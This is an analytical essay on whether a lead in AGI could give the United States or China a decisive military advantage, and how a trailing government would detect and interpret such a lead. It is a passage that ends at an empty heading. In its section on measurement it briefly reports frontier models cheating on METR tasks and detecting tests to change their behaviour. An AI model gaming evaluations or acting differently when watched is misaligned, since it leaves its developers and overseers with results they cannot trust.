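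An attacker that needs new satellites and thousands of interceptors must wait for factories to build them, and its rival may notice. Software is the exception, because an AI could find a flaw and write the code to exploit it in days. The worst case is therefore probably a hidden flaw in a nuclear command system that the enemy's AI discovers before the owner does. Fearon's and Weisiger's arguments both rely on air gaps, the physical separation of such systems from other networks. Weisiger says that an AGI would have no reliable way around them. But attackers have sometimes crossed air gaps, as when Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached machines that had no connection to the internet. A government planning a nuclear first strike, however, would need an attack that worked against every important system at once, and would have to trust that it had worked.

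Fearon points out that even a successful attack on command and communications would disable nuclear forces only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side recovered.

The threshold therefore depends partly on what the trailing state does. If it begins to disperse its launchers and check its command systems as soon as it sees the danger, its rival needs a larger lead to disarm it. If it does nothing for ten years, a much smaller lead might be enough.

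Countries without nuclear weapons have fewer options. Fearon expects AGI to make conventional forces more effective, citing Azerbaijan's use of drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The first state to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or territory that a nuclear power did not consider vital. He mentions the possibility of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers must expose themselves to cross ground, but he is less sure of this than of his nuclear argument.

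### Turning capability into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. It would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might prove unworkable in some cases. For example, an AI might design an excellent interceptor that costs more than the missiles it is meant to stop.

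Weisiger adds difficulties that come from war itself. Opponents vary their tactics to avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 succeeded through deception, but it was a huge gamble, because a quicker French response could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have found the same plan, or a better one, and still been unable to remove the risk. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target. An AI-enabled army would therefore need constant replacements, and its advantage would depend on how quickly industry could supply them.

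He also argues that military victory does not produce political control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. This is true, but it supports the premise's critics only weakly, because American forces overthrew both governments within months. A leader in Beijing or Washington who fears being overthrown will not be much reassured that the occupiers would later struggle to govern.

A lead in AI models can disappear in the time armed forces take to adopt them. According to *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 essay in The Cipher Brief, the US military can take over a year to certify vendors and models. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and the Pentagon fields it the following January. If a Chinese laboratory matches the model in April and the Chinese army fields its version six months later, China would have a working weapon in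 October, three months before the United States, despite being three months behind in AI. Aaron Estes of the security firm Binary Defense similarly argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that a three-month gap can quickly vanish if the other side is better at using AI in operations.

The history of military innovation gives this view some support. Mitre told the senators that the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe at least five separate races between the United States and China, including one to integrate AI into the economy and another to integrate it into national security organisations. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting on the most capable systems and China as betting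 on using good enough ones everywhere.

The history might not apply if AI could do the work of adopting new technology. Amadori and colleagues' list of capabilities includes the automation of key industries, which could make production grow explosively. A state whose robots built the factories and whose AI trained the troops would not need years to build an army around a new idea. But robotics has progressed more slowly than software, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives this as a reason to doubt that AI will soon allow anyone to make weapons fast enough to dominate.

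### How a lead can shrink

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether anyone could stay far enough ahead. AI laboratories cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. People generally rate the leading companies' security at two or three on a scale from one to five, where five means protection against the most serious efforts of well-resourced states. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. If each further advance costs more than the last, it may be cheaper to catch up than to lead.

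Stealing a rival's model would not by itself restore equality, because the model needs chips to run on. If AI systems do the research, a country with a seventh of its rival's computing power could copy the rival's best AI researcher but run only a seventh as many copies. It would fall behind again unless it could keep stealing models or use its chips much more efficiently.

A decisive advantage also requires some group of people to remain in charge of the most powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make this harder. The rapid progress that could give a state a decisive lead might therefore cause it to lose control of the AI.

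Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It's too early to judge the later cycles, but so far the Chinese companies have not fallen too far behind to catch up.

### What a lead of a few months amounts to

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. A four-month lead therefore makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

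| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 4,096 |

The slower rates in the table are based on measured AI progress. Amadori and colleagues cite work from early 2025 by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which found that the length of task an AI could complete on its own was doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at about four months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Nobody has observed a doubling time of one month, which represents an intelligence explosion here.

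Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive because, he argues, a few months of a rapid intelligence explosion could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. But this does not mean the lead would keep growing. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and its capability starts doubling every month from 1 January. The follower reaches the same starting point on 1 May, when the leader has doubled four times and is 16 times as capable. If the follower has enough chips to accelerate in the same way, both then double every month, and the leader remains 16 times as capable and four months ahead.

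If progress later slowed to one doubling every eight months, the follower would close most of the gap within four months, leaving the leader only about 1.4 times as capable. The leader would have to turn its sixteenfold advantage into working weapons before it disappeared. A lead can grow without limit only if progress keeps accelerating or the follower cannot accelerate in the same way, perhaps for lack of chips.

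None of these ratios measures military power, so knowing the lead in months and the exact doubling time would not be enough to predict who would win a war. An AI that can handle programming tasks sixteen times as long might be no better at finding submarines, if the main obstacle is a shortage of sensors. But it might also find a flaw in an air defence network that a slightly weaker system would miss.

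### The gap between the United States and China in 2026

Estimates published in 2026 disagree about which country leads, mostly because they measure different things.

| What it measures | Estimate | Ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best AI models | 2 to 3 months | United States | The Cipher Brief |
| Share of the world's AI computing power | About 70 per cent against 10 per cent | United States | Kahl |
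| Share of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024 | 54 per cent in China | China | The Cipher Brief |
| New electricity capacity each year | More in China than in the rest of the world combined | China | The Cipher Brief |

The Cipher Brief essay puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months and says it was once thought to exceed a year. It gives no source or method for the current figure. A comparison of released models would also miss any that laboratories kept private. If the figure is right, and capability doubles every four months, the best American models are about 1.4 to 1.7 times as capable as the best Chinese ones. If the doubling time fell to one month and the gap stayed the same, they would be four to eight times as capable.

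The figures for computing power come from Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They count the shares that American and Chinese companies control, so they are a better guide to how quickly each country could build and run future systems than to the systems it has now. Kahl considers the difference between the two countries' best models already marginal for everyday work such as summarising documents or writing routine code. The gap in computing power might also narrow, since the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the Nvidia H200, a powerful American AI chip.

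If the recognition argument is about self-improving software, the American advantage in computing power is probably the most important number in the table, because it would let American laboratories run more automated researchers even if China had equally good models. If the argument is about drones and interceptors, robots and electricity matter more. Neither country seems close to an advantage that would let it disarm the other, though these estimates don't measure how close either is.

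### If the threshold is a slope

Kahl thinks the race has no single finish line. He expects that the United States and China may each lead in different parts of AI, which he calls asymmetric bipolarity. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* goes further, describing AI as a continuous technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is sceptical of the decisive strategic advantage but not of AI.

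Like *The Manhattan Trap*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may depend on the distance between rivals rather than on any one level of capability. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29.

Gradual progress in AI can still lead to a sudden change in what a state can do. In the missile example, when the defence stops each of the thirty warheads with a probability of 95 per cent, there is about a one-in-five chance that it stops them all. At 99 per cent the chance is about three in four, and at 99.8 per cent it is well over nine in ten. A slight improvement in the interceptors therefore makes successful retaliation unlikely rather than likely. The critics are right that AI has no obvious finish line, but a military balance that depends on AI could still have a range in which small improvements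 have large effects. The state behind would not know exactly where that range began, and could shift it by building more missiles.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state to get AGI dominates its rival in every domain. This version of the premise is very hard to defend, because it would require AGI, superhuman weapons and the collapse of nuclear deterrence to arrive almost together. A rival a few months behind would probably have its own AGI before the leader could build the hardware to disarm it.

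The evidence does not rule out a more limited version of the claim, that a state might gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power if it were far ahead for several years, kept control of its systems, protected them from theft and faced a rival that failed to adapt its forces. But all four conditions would have to hold at once, and the trailing state can affect at least two of them, by stealing the technology and by protecting its nuclear weapons.

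The premise is most plausible for countries without nuclear weapons and for disputes over particular places. A moderate lead, if put to use quickly, might be enough to win a war over Taiwan without threatening the survival of the United States or China. The state that was behind would have reason to fear such a lead, but much less reason to risk a nuclear war than if it faced losing its own independence.

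## Recognition: how a government would know that a rival is close

A dangerous lead can provoke an attack only if the trailing state notices it. Its government has to judge how capable the rival's best systems are, how capable its own are, and what the difference would mean in a war. There may be no obvious moment to make this judgment. CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But it warns that these phases may blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither discrete nor observable.

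### Chips, power and money

The physical inputs to AI (chips, data centres and electricity) are the easiest things to observe, but national electricity statistics reveal very little. In his April 2026 testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan reported that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. A one-gigawatt data centre, which is about as large as AI sites now get, would need less than 0.2 per cent of that. So an analyst would have to find the site itself from satellite images, grid connections or orders for cooling equipment.

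Chip counts are more useful but easy to misread. According to Chan, Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000. Both companies' chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, but Huawei connects hundreds of its chips into systems that perform well. Chan also thinks smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad have probably helped Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones. Neither would appear in a count of legal imports or of data centres in China.

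Laboratories also learn to get more out of each chip. Alibaba has worked on storing the numbers inside its models in four bits instead of sixteen, which have been common. The same memory can then hold a model about four times as large, with some loss of quality. An agency that estimated a rival's progress from its hardware alone would miss these gains.

A satellite image cannot show what a laboratory's chips are doing. Suppose the laboratory moves 200,000 of its 500,000 chips from answering customers' questions to running automated researchers. It may have just started the intelligence explosion that its rival fears, but the building looks the same and draws about the same power.

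Spending is a similarly weak sign that a rival is close. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had plans in April to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. A government can tell from these figures who can afford to train very large models, but not whether the money will pay for a decisive weapon or a consumer product. Much of the equipment will also not be running for a year or more.

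### Published results, stolen secrets and laboratories' claims

Many Chinese laboratories release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, along with detailed technical reports. An American agency can download these models and test them as thoroughly as it likes. Most of the best American models are closed, so a Chinese agency can query the public version but cannot examine its weights. Chan says American companies also share less of their most advanced research than they used to. If the United States is ahead, China needs evidence more but gets less of it from public sources.

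A published model shows only the least a laboratory can do, since the laboratory may be keeping a better one private. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that agreements based on trust are worthless without open access to scientific literature. It added that the United States and its allies still lacked the means to gather enough detail about Chinese programmes to make rational decisions.

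An agency can also watch the wrong kind of research. An essay in *American Affairs* criticises Americans for judging the race by benchmark scores, the size of data centres and timelines to AGI, and rarely by the categories the Chinese emphasise. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes China's support for AI in robots and drones, which it pursues partly as a different path to AGI. If that path worked, an American agency that tracked only language models might notice late.

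Espionage could fill many of these gaps. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI development closely, because American companies probably won't have good enough security to prevent it. He adds that spying on current work is far easier than predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology. China might steal the plans for a new training method and still not know whether it would lead to better chatbots or to a missile defence.

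Espionage also complicates the recognition argument. A government with excellent access to its rival's laboratory can see a lead forming, but it can also steal the methods and perhaps the model. The better its access, the smaller the lead is likely to be, unless the government lacks the chips to use what it steals. A rival with perfect security could build a larger lead, but the government would have less reason to be sure that the lead existed.

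The laboratories' own statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but a company may exaggerate its progress to attract investment or play it down to avoid regulation or theft. A foreign intelligence service can't easily tell which motive is stronger in a particular announcement. It might do better to look for costly actions that fit the announcement, such as a laboratory diverting chips from paying customers to its own research.

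### When developers cannot measure it themselves

Even a spy inside a laboratory would learn only what the laboratory knew, and in 2026 developers and their testers have had trouble measuring what their own systems can do.

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours, if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, to over 270 hours, if they counted as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it had said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

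The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, or slightly more than four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is about eighteen months of progress, far more than the two to three months The Cipher Brief estimated for the whole gap between the best American and Chinese models. Even with METR's complete data, a foreign government could not have told whether this model was roughly on trend or far ahead of it.

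In a second example, a model's score depended on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The lower score came from a standard harness (the program that presents the task to the model and handles its memory), and the higher one came from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. But a rival government would care more about what the model could do with the best harness its developer had, which might be secret.

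Models can also distort test results. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A laboratory might then underestimate its own model, and a spy who stole the test results would underestimate it too.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, reported on a discussion of AGI and global risk. Participants thought that definitions of AGI based on benchmarks were poorly suited to assessing strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate a large part of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

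The laboratories have begun to publish figures on the first of these. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This work was done under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI also said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

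It is hard to tell from these numbers how much faster research is going. Suppose Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people took as long as before over everything else. The work would take 74 per cent of the old time, so research would go about 35 per cent faster. At a share of 90 per cent, it would go ten times faster. By the same arithmetic, a rise from 26 to 36 per cent would speed research up by only about 16 per cent, while a rise from 80 to 90 per cent could double its speed. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to check the work and experiments still need chips. A government that watched the published share rise steadily might underestimate how much research would speed up at high shares.

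### How much a warning should change a government's mind

Since no single indicator is conclusive, a government has to combine weak ones. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is near a decisive lead. Its intelligence service has a method that gives a warning in 80 per cent of cases where the rival is near one, and in 10 per cent of cases where it isn't. The method then gives a warning.

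In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations that look the same to the government, the rival is near a decisive lead in 50. The method gives a warning in 40 of those 50, and a false warning in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 warnings are correct, so a warning should raise the government's estimate of the chance that the rival is close from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent, which means the rival is still probably not close.

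A second method with the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, would also give a warning in 32 of the 40 true cases and 9.5 of the 95 false ones. When both methods give a warning, the chance that it is true rises to about 77 per cent. But if the second warning comes from another agency that read the same intercepted email, it appears in all 135 cases, and the chance stays at 30 per cent however many agencies repeat the report.

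Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If the second warning has an even chance of merely repeating the first, the belief should rise only to about 41 per cent. A prime minister who doesn't ask where each report came from could easily put it at 77 per cent instead.

People in a small field often draw on the same sources. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says, citing WIRED, that the key work on the American chip controls of October 2022 can be traced to several people who overlapped at CSET and in a White House science office. One of them had previously studied existential risk at Oxford. They may well have been right about chips, but when a president hears the same view from a think tank, an adviser and a laboratory, all three may have taken it from the same source.

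The starting belief also matters a great deal. The table shows how three officials should respond to the same independent warnings.

| Belief before any warning | After one warning | After two independent warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 30 per cent | 77 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 67 per cent | 94 per cent |

The officials in the first and last rows could read the same file, reason correctly and still disagree about whether there is a crisis. Whether any of these beliefs would make an attack attractive depends on how harmful war and falling behind would be.

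Fewer false alarms would help this government more than better detection. If the method caught every true case instead of 80 per cent, a single warning would raise the government's belief from 5 to about 34 per cent. If it still caught 80 per cent but gave false alarms in only 2 per cent of harmless cases, the same warning would raise that belief to about 68 per cent.

Nobody knows the real error rates. An air force can test a radar by flying its own planes towards it, but an intelligence service has no true cases to test its methods on, because no country has come near a decisive lead in AI. If the false-alarm rate in the example could be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent, the belief after one warning could be anywhere from 46 to 12 per cent. An agency that reported "30 per cent" would be claiming more precision than it had.

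### Dismissing the danger, or noticing too late

The official who starts at 0.1 per cent is in some ways the more worrying one. He may think he is being properly sceptical, but his starting estimate is so low that two good, independent warnings will still leave him thinking the danger is very unlikely. Rendall and colleagues predict that policymakers will take this attitude and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The most dangerous fiction*, on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race.

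A government may struggle to recognize that a rival is close partly because nobody can clearly describe what to look for. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't give an intelligence service anything to search for.

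The absence of a warning can also mislead a government. If the method in the example is as good as its makers think and gives no warning, the chance that a rival is near a decisive lead falls from 5 to about 1 per cent. But if the rival hides its work so well that the method would detect a true case only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 4 per cent. A government that didn't know about the concealment would still put the chance at about 1 per cent and feel much safer than it should.

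Delaney thinks the speed of progress also matters. If AI improves very suddenly, perhaps because of a large algorithmic breakthrough, the trailing state may not notice in time. If AI improves very slowly, the trailing state will notice, but the leader may never get a decisive advantage. He expects a pace between these extremes, with changes over months or years that China would have time to detect.

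That time has to cover collecting evidence, assessing it and persuading the cabinet to listen. If this took an intelligence service three months during an intelligence explosion, the cabinet would be discussing a system that the rival had long since replaced.

Key members of the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Transformer. A free product that anyone could try seems to have worried them when years of technical papers had not. If other governments also respond mainly to public demonstrations, a laboratory that kept its best systems secret might not alarm them until it used those systems.

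### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

Most versions of the recognition argument assume the United States is ahead, so the beliefs of Chinese leaders matter most. The public evidence is about whether China is trying to build AGI, which is a slightly different question, because a government with no interest in building AGI could still be terrified that someone else would.

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and that achieving AGI is not their goal, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about it. An essay from his newsletter, High Capacity, reproduced on the site Personal Learnings, examines the official documents. China's 2017 national AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing, and the more recent "AI+" initiative, which promotes the use of AI across the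 economy, does not mention it directly. Because Chan writes the newsletter, the essay does not independently confirm his testimony.

The Wire China reports no signs of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. An article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) contrasts American officials who obsess over AGI with Chinese policymakers who care more about deploying AI widely and quickly. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, held a study session on AI, and according to AEI the state broadcaster's headline stressed self-reliance. Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology at that session. His remark shows that he takes AI seriously, but not that he is focused on AGI, since he could have said the same if he saw AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

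By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top priority within the Party's planning system, a project that could close the gap with American companies and tie AGI to the Party's rule. One piece of evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry. The institute shows that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, but it is weaker evidence about the leadership's priorities, since a large state can pay for many research institutes.

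Translation makes the dispute harder to settle. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, so readers who expect to find an AGI programme and readers who don't may both read the same sentence as support for their view.

In its August 2026 report, CNAS considers four interpretations of Chinese policy. It concludes that none is enough on its own and that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. This seems the safest reading of the public evidence, since it fits both the existence of the institute in Beijing and the absence of a Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

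There is less evidence about how Beijing sees the American programme. An essay in China-US Focus describes a series of American executive orders as a strategy for technological leadership in AGI, with the Stargate data-centre project as its cornerstone, though one of the orders dates from Trump's first term and, judging by its title, was about AI in general. The essay shows that a Chinese reader can find an AGI strategy in American documents, much as the Jamestown Foundation finds one in Chinese documents. A Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues also includes a comparison of the two countries' paths to AGI. Chinese scholars have noticed the subject, but nobody outside the leadership can say how much of their work reaches Xi.

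Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He expects Chinese situational awareness to grow as AI becomes more capable. He is unsure mainly because influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. If they stay sceptical and are wrong, China may work on other methods and be caught by surprise. His estimate is a personal judgement about what China would come to believe, and it rests on little direct evidence from Chinese leaders.

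China's response to American chip restrictions suggests that its leaders are more likely to react to a visible loss than to a forecast. Chan calls China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. He says that it became much more urgent after American restrictions on Huawei, and later on advanced chips, shocked the Chinese system. Those restrictions took away something that Chinese companies were already using. Beijing has not responded in the same way to American predictions about AGI. Chinese leaders might therefore recognise a decisive lead only when it began to hurt them.

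### Whether better information calms a crisis

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that more information could reduce the danger created by uncertainty. She thinks the most dangerous period is the "pre-AGI zone", in which states know that powerful AI is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Because the danger comes from the period before AGI, she argues, a faster and more open route to it could be safer than a slow and secret one.

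Kreps has in mind a moderate openness in which governments and competitors can see test results, the size of computing clusters and basic facts about each model. She does not expect laboratories to publish their code. States could track computing power, audit hardware and monitor patterns in data centres' energy use. Once AGI arrived, both sides might also use it, for example, to simulate how a blockade would affect each country, and so be less likely to misread each other's moves.

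An audit could undo part of the effect of a false alarm. Suppose the government in the earlier example has had one warning and puts the chance that its rival is near a decisive lead at 30 per cent. The rival then lets inspectors check its chips, and they find nothing suspicious. If a rival that is near a decisive lead would pass this audit 40 per cent of the time, and one that is not would pass 95 per cent of the time, the government's estimate falls to about 15 per cent. A stricter audit would reassure the government more but would also expose more of the rival's secrets.

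Kreps admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that opens its laboratories while its rival keeps its own closed is at a disadvantage. She suggests small, verifiable steps. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about inspecting AI itself, because civilian and military AI are often the same thing and inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

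The argument for speed is the weaker part of Kreps's case. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period, but more would happen in each month of it, and intelligence services would have less time to understand it. The race may also reduce openness, because outsiders who have less time to test a model will know less about it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, notes that companies now describe external testing that lasts from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts AI that can do almost any valuable computer task by the end of 2027. Institutions for sharing information that take ten years to build would be useful only if Kreps is right about the date.

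Researchers at CSIS raise a different problem, which is that a government's methods of gathering information can themselves be dangerous. Their work concerns nuclear crises, but much of it applies to spying on AI laboratories. They examined 28 technologies for watching an adversary and identified eight features that can create this danger. Some features tempt the watcher to act. For instance, a sensor that spots mobile missiles leaving their base also gives the watcher a chance to destroy them before they disappear. Other features alarm the target, because the technology has entered its territory or networks, or could do damage as well as observe.

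Suppose Chinese hackers enter an American AI laboratory's network only to find out how fast its automated research is going. Their access might also let them corrupt a training run. If the Americans discover them, they can't be sure whether the hackers came to spy or to sabotage, a confusion that CSIS warns of. Meanwhile, the hackers may have learned that the laboratory is two months from a breakthrough and that they could stop it immediately.

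Even ordinary surveillance can bring states close to war. Hersman and Stadler recall that Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, and that President Trump reportedly authorised strikes in response before calling them off. They also found that policymakers in the CSIS exercises saw a political signal in nearly every use of a surveillance system, while technical experts saw most of the systems just as tools. An agency might therefore use surveillance to settle a factual question and have the other side treat it as a threat.

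Kreps and the CSIS researchers are mostly discussing different kinds of information. Sharing test results or allowing an audit is less likely to start a crisis than spying, because a state that finds a spy in its network has good reason to fear what else he was doing there. But shared information is also easier to fake or withhold. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a decisive lead will trust such information least when it matters most, and would then be likely to return to spying.

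Delaney notes that someone who wants states to keep each other from racing might prefer AI laboratories to have weaker security than they could, so that rivals can see what they are doing. But a rival that could see into a laboratory could probably also steal from it, and criminals or terrorists might be able to as well.

Openness will not calm a rival if the truth is alarming, so Kreps's argument is strongest when both sides fear a lead that doesn't exist, as with the missile gap.

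Governments can also cause alarm by discussing what evidence would justify action. Jacob Stokes, the lead author of the CNAS report, wants American agencies to assess what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures against Chinese AI, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. Setting such a standard in advance could stop a president from acting on one bad report. But the CNAS report also discusses bombing data centres as the last and most dangerous option. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in a Chinese Party-run newspaper, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the ideas could become official American policy.

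## Intentions: whether a rival's lead must be read as a threat

If Japan learned in 2029 that China was eighteen months ahead of everyone else in AI and had begun to turn its lead into weapons, the Japanese government would probably treat the news as an emergency. If the United States had the same lead and the same systems, Japanese ministers might worry about their software industry and about depending even more on Washington, but they wouldn't expect an invasion. Japan has no nuclear weapons and probably couldn't defend itself against either country, so it would react differently because of what it believes about their intentions.

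Chip counts and stolen test results are evidence about a rival's capability, meaning what it could do. To judge its intentions, meaning what it would choose to do, a government has to look at how the rival has behaved, what it has promised, who holds office there and what kinds of weapons it builds. The third premise of the recognition argument, that the trailing state reads its rival's lead as a mortal threat, therefore doesn't follow from the second.

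Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that if Beijing came to welcome American leadership in AI, the United States would no longer need to fear a preventive attack from China. He considers this hope ambitious for now and expects reassurance to work better on other countries. But he warns against assuming that the current hostility will last, since both countries will probably change leaders before AGI arrives.

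Mueller gives two other reasons why Chinese leaders might stay calm. They might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and use it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. There is some evidence against this second reason. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a 2025 Columbia University thesis by W. Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

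A government might also dismiss a hostile rival's lead because it thinks the rival couldn't do much with the lead. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026) takes this view of China. It argues that a gap between great powers matters only if it is large enough to undermine the security of the American homeland, which nuclear deterrence protects. But that argument rejects the idea of a threshold past which a lead becomes decisive. If such a threshold exists, the trailing state can stay calm only if it trusts the leader not to use its advantage.

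### A promise not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could create such trust in an adversary. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Restraint is a strategy in which the United States decides not to pose such a threat, even if its AI would by default let it trample its adversaries easily. Keeping the two countries' AI roughly equal and not building superintelligence at all are other ways of calming a rival, but they fall outside this definition. CSIS also recommends "restraint", but uses the word for a broad foreign policy of fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy.

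Patell and Guest argue that the United States would offer such reassurance to spare itself a war, not because it owes its adversaries anything. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable, even though this made it less able to win a nuclear war.

US restraint seems almost hopeless as a way to reassure an adversary that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, because that adversary would need an almost perfect guarantee. In practice, the adversary may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain one, or that the United States would want to use one against it. The adversary may also expect to catch up later, in which case US restraint would have to last only until then.

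### How much fear it takes to start a war

An appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* shows why reducing an adversary's fear might be enough to prevent an attack. The trailing state attacks only if *p* × *V* exceeds *c*, where *p* is the chance that the leader tramples it, *V* is the harm this would do, and *c* is the cost of a preventive war. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 20, the trailing state attacks when it puts the chance of being trampled above 20 per cent.

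Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance that the United States would trample them if it could. If they are sure that it will be able to, American reassurance would have to lower that figure to 20 per cent to remove their reason to attack. But suppose they see only a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get one. The overall chance of being trampled is then 24 per cent, slightly above the 20 per cent at which they would attack. Reassurance that lowered the 80 per cent to 60 would reduce the overall chance to 18 per cent. Chinese leaders would then have no reason to attack, even though they still thought the United States would probably trample them if it could.

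The model assumes that a preventive attack always works. If it worked only half the time, the threshold for attacking would rise to 40 per cent. A war between nuclear powers might also do far more damage than the model's figure of 20, making an attack even less attractive. But by the same sums, a small increase in fear could start a war. Mueller advises a country leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential if its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has relatively little influence over such claims, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to make large claims and attract investment.

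### When the promise outlives the person who made it

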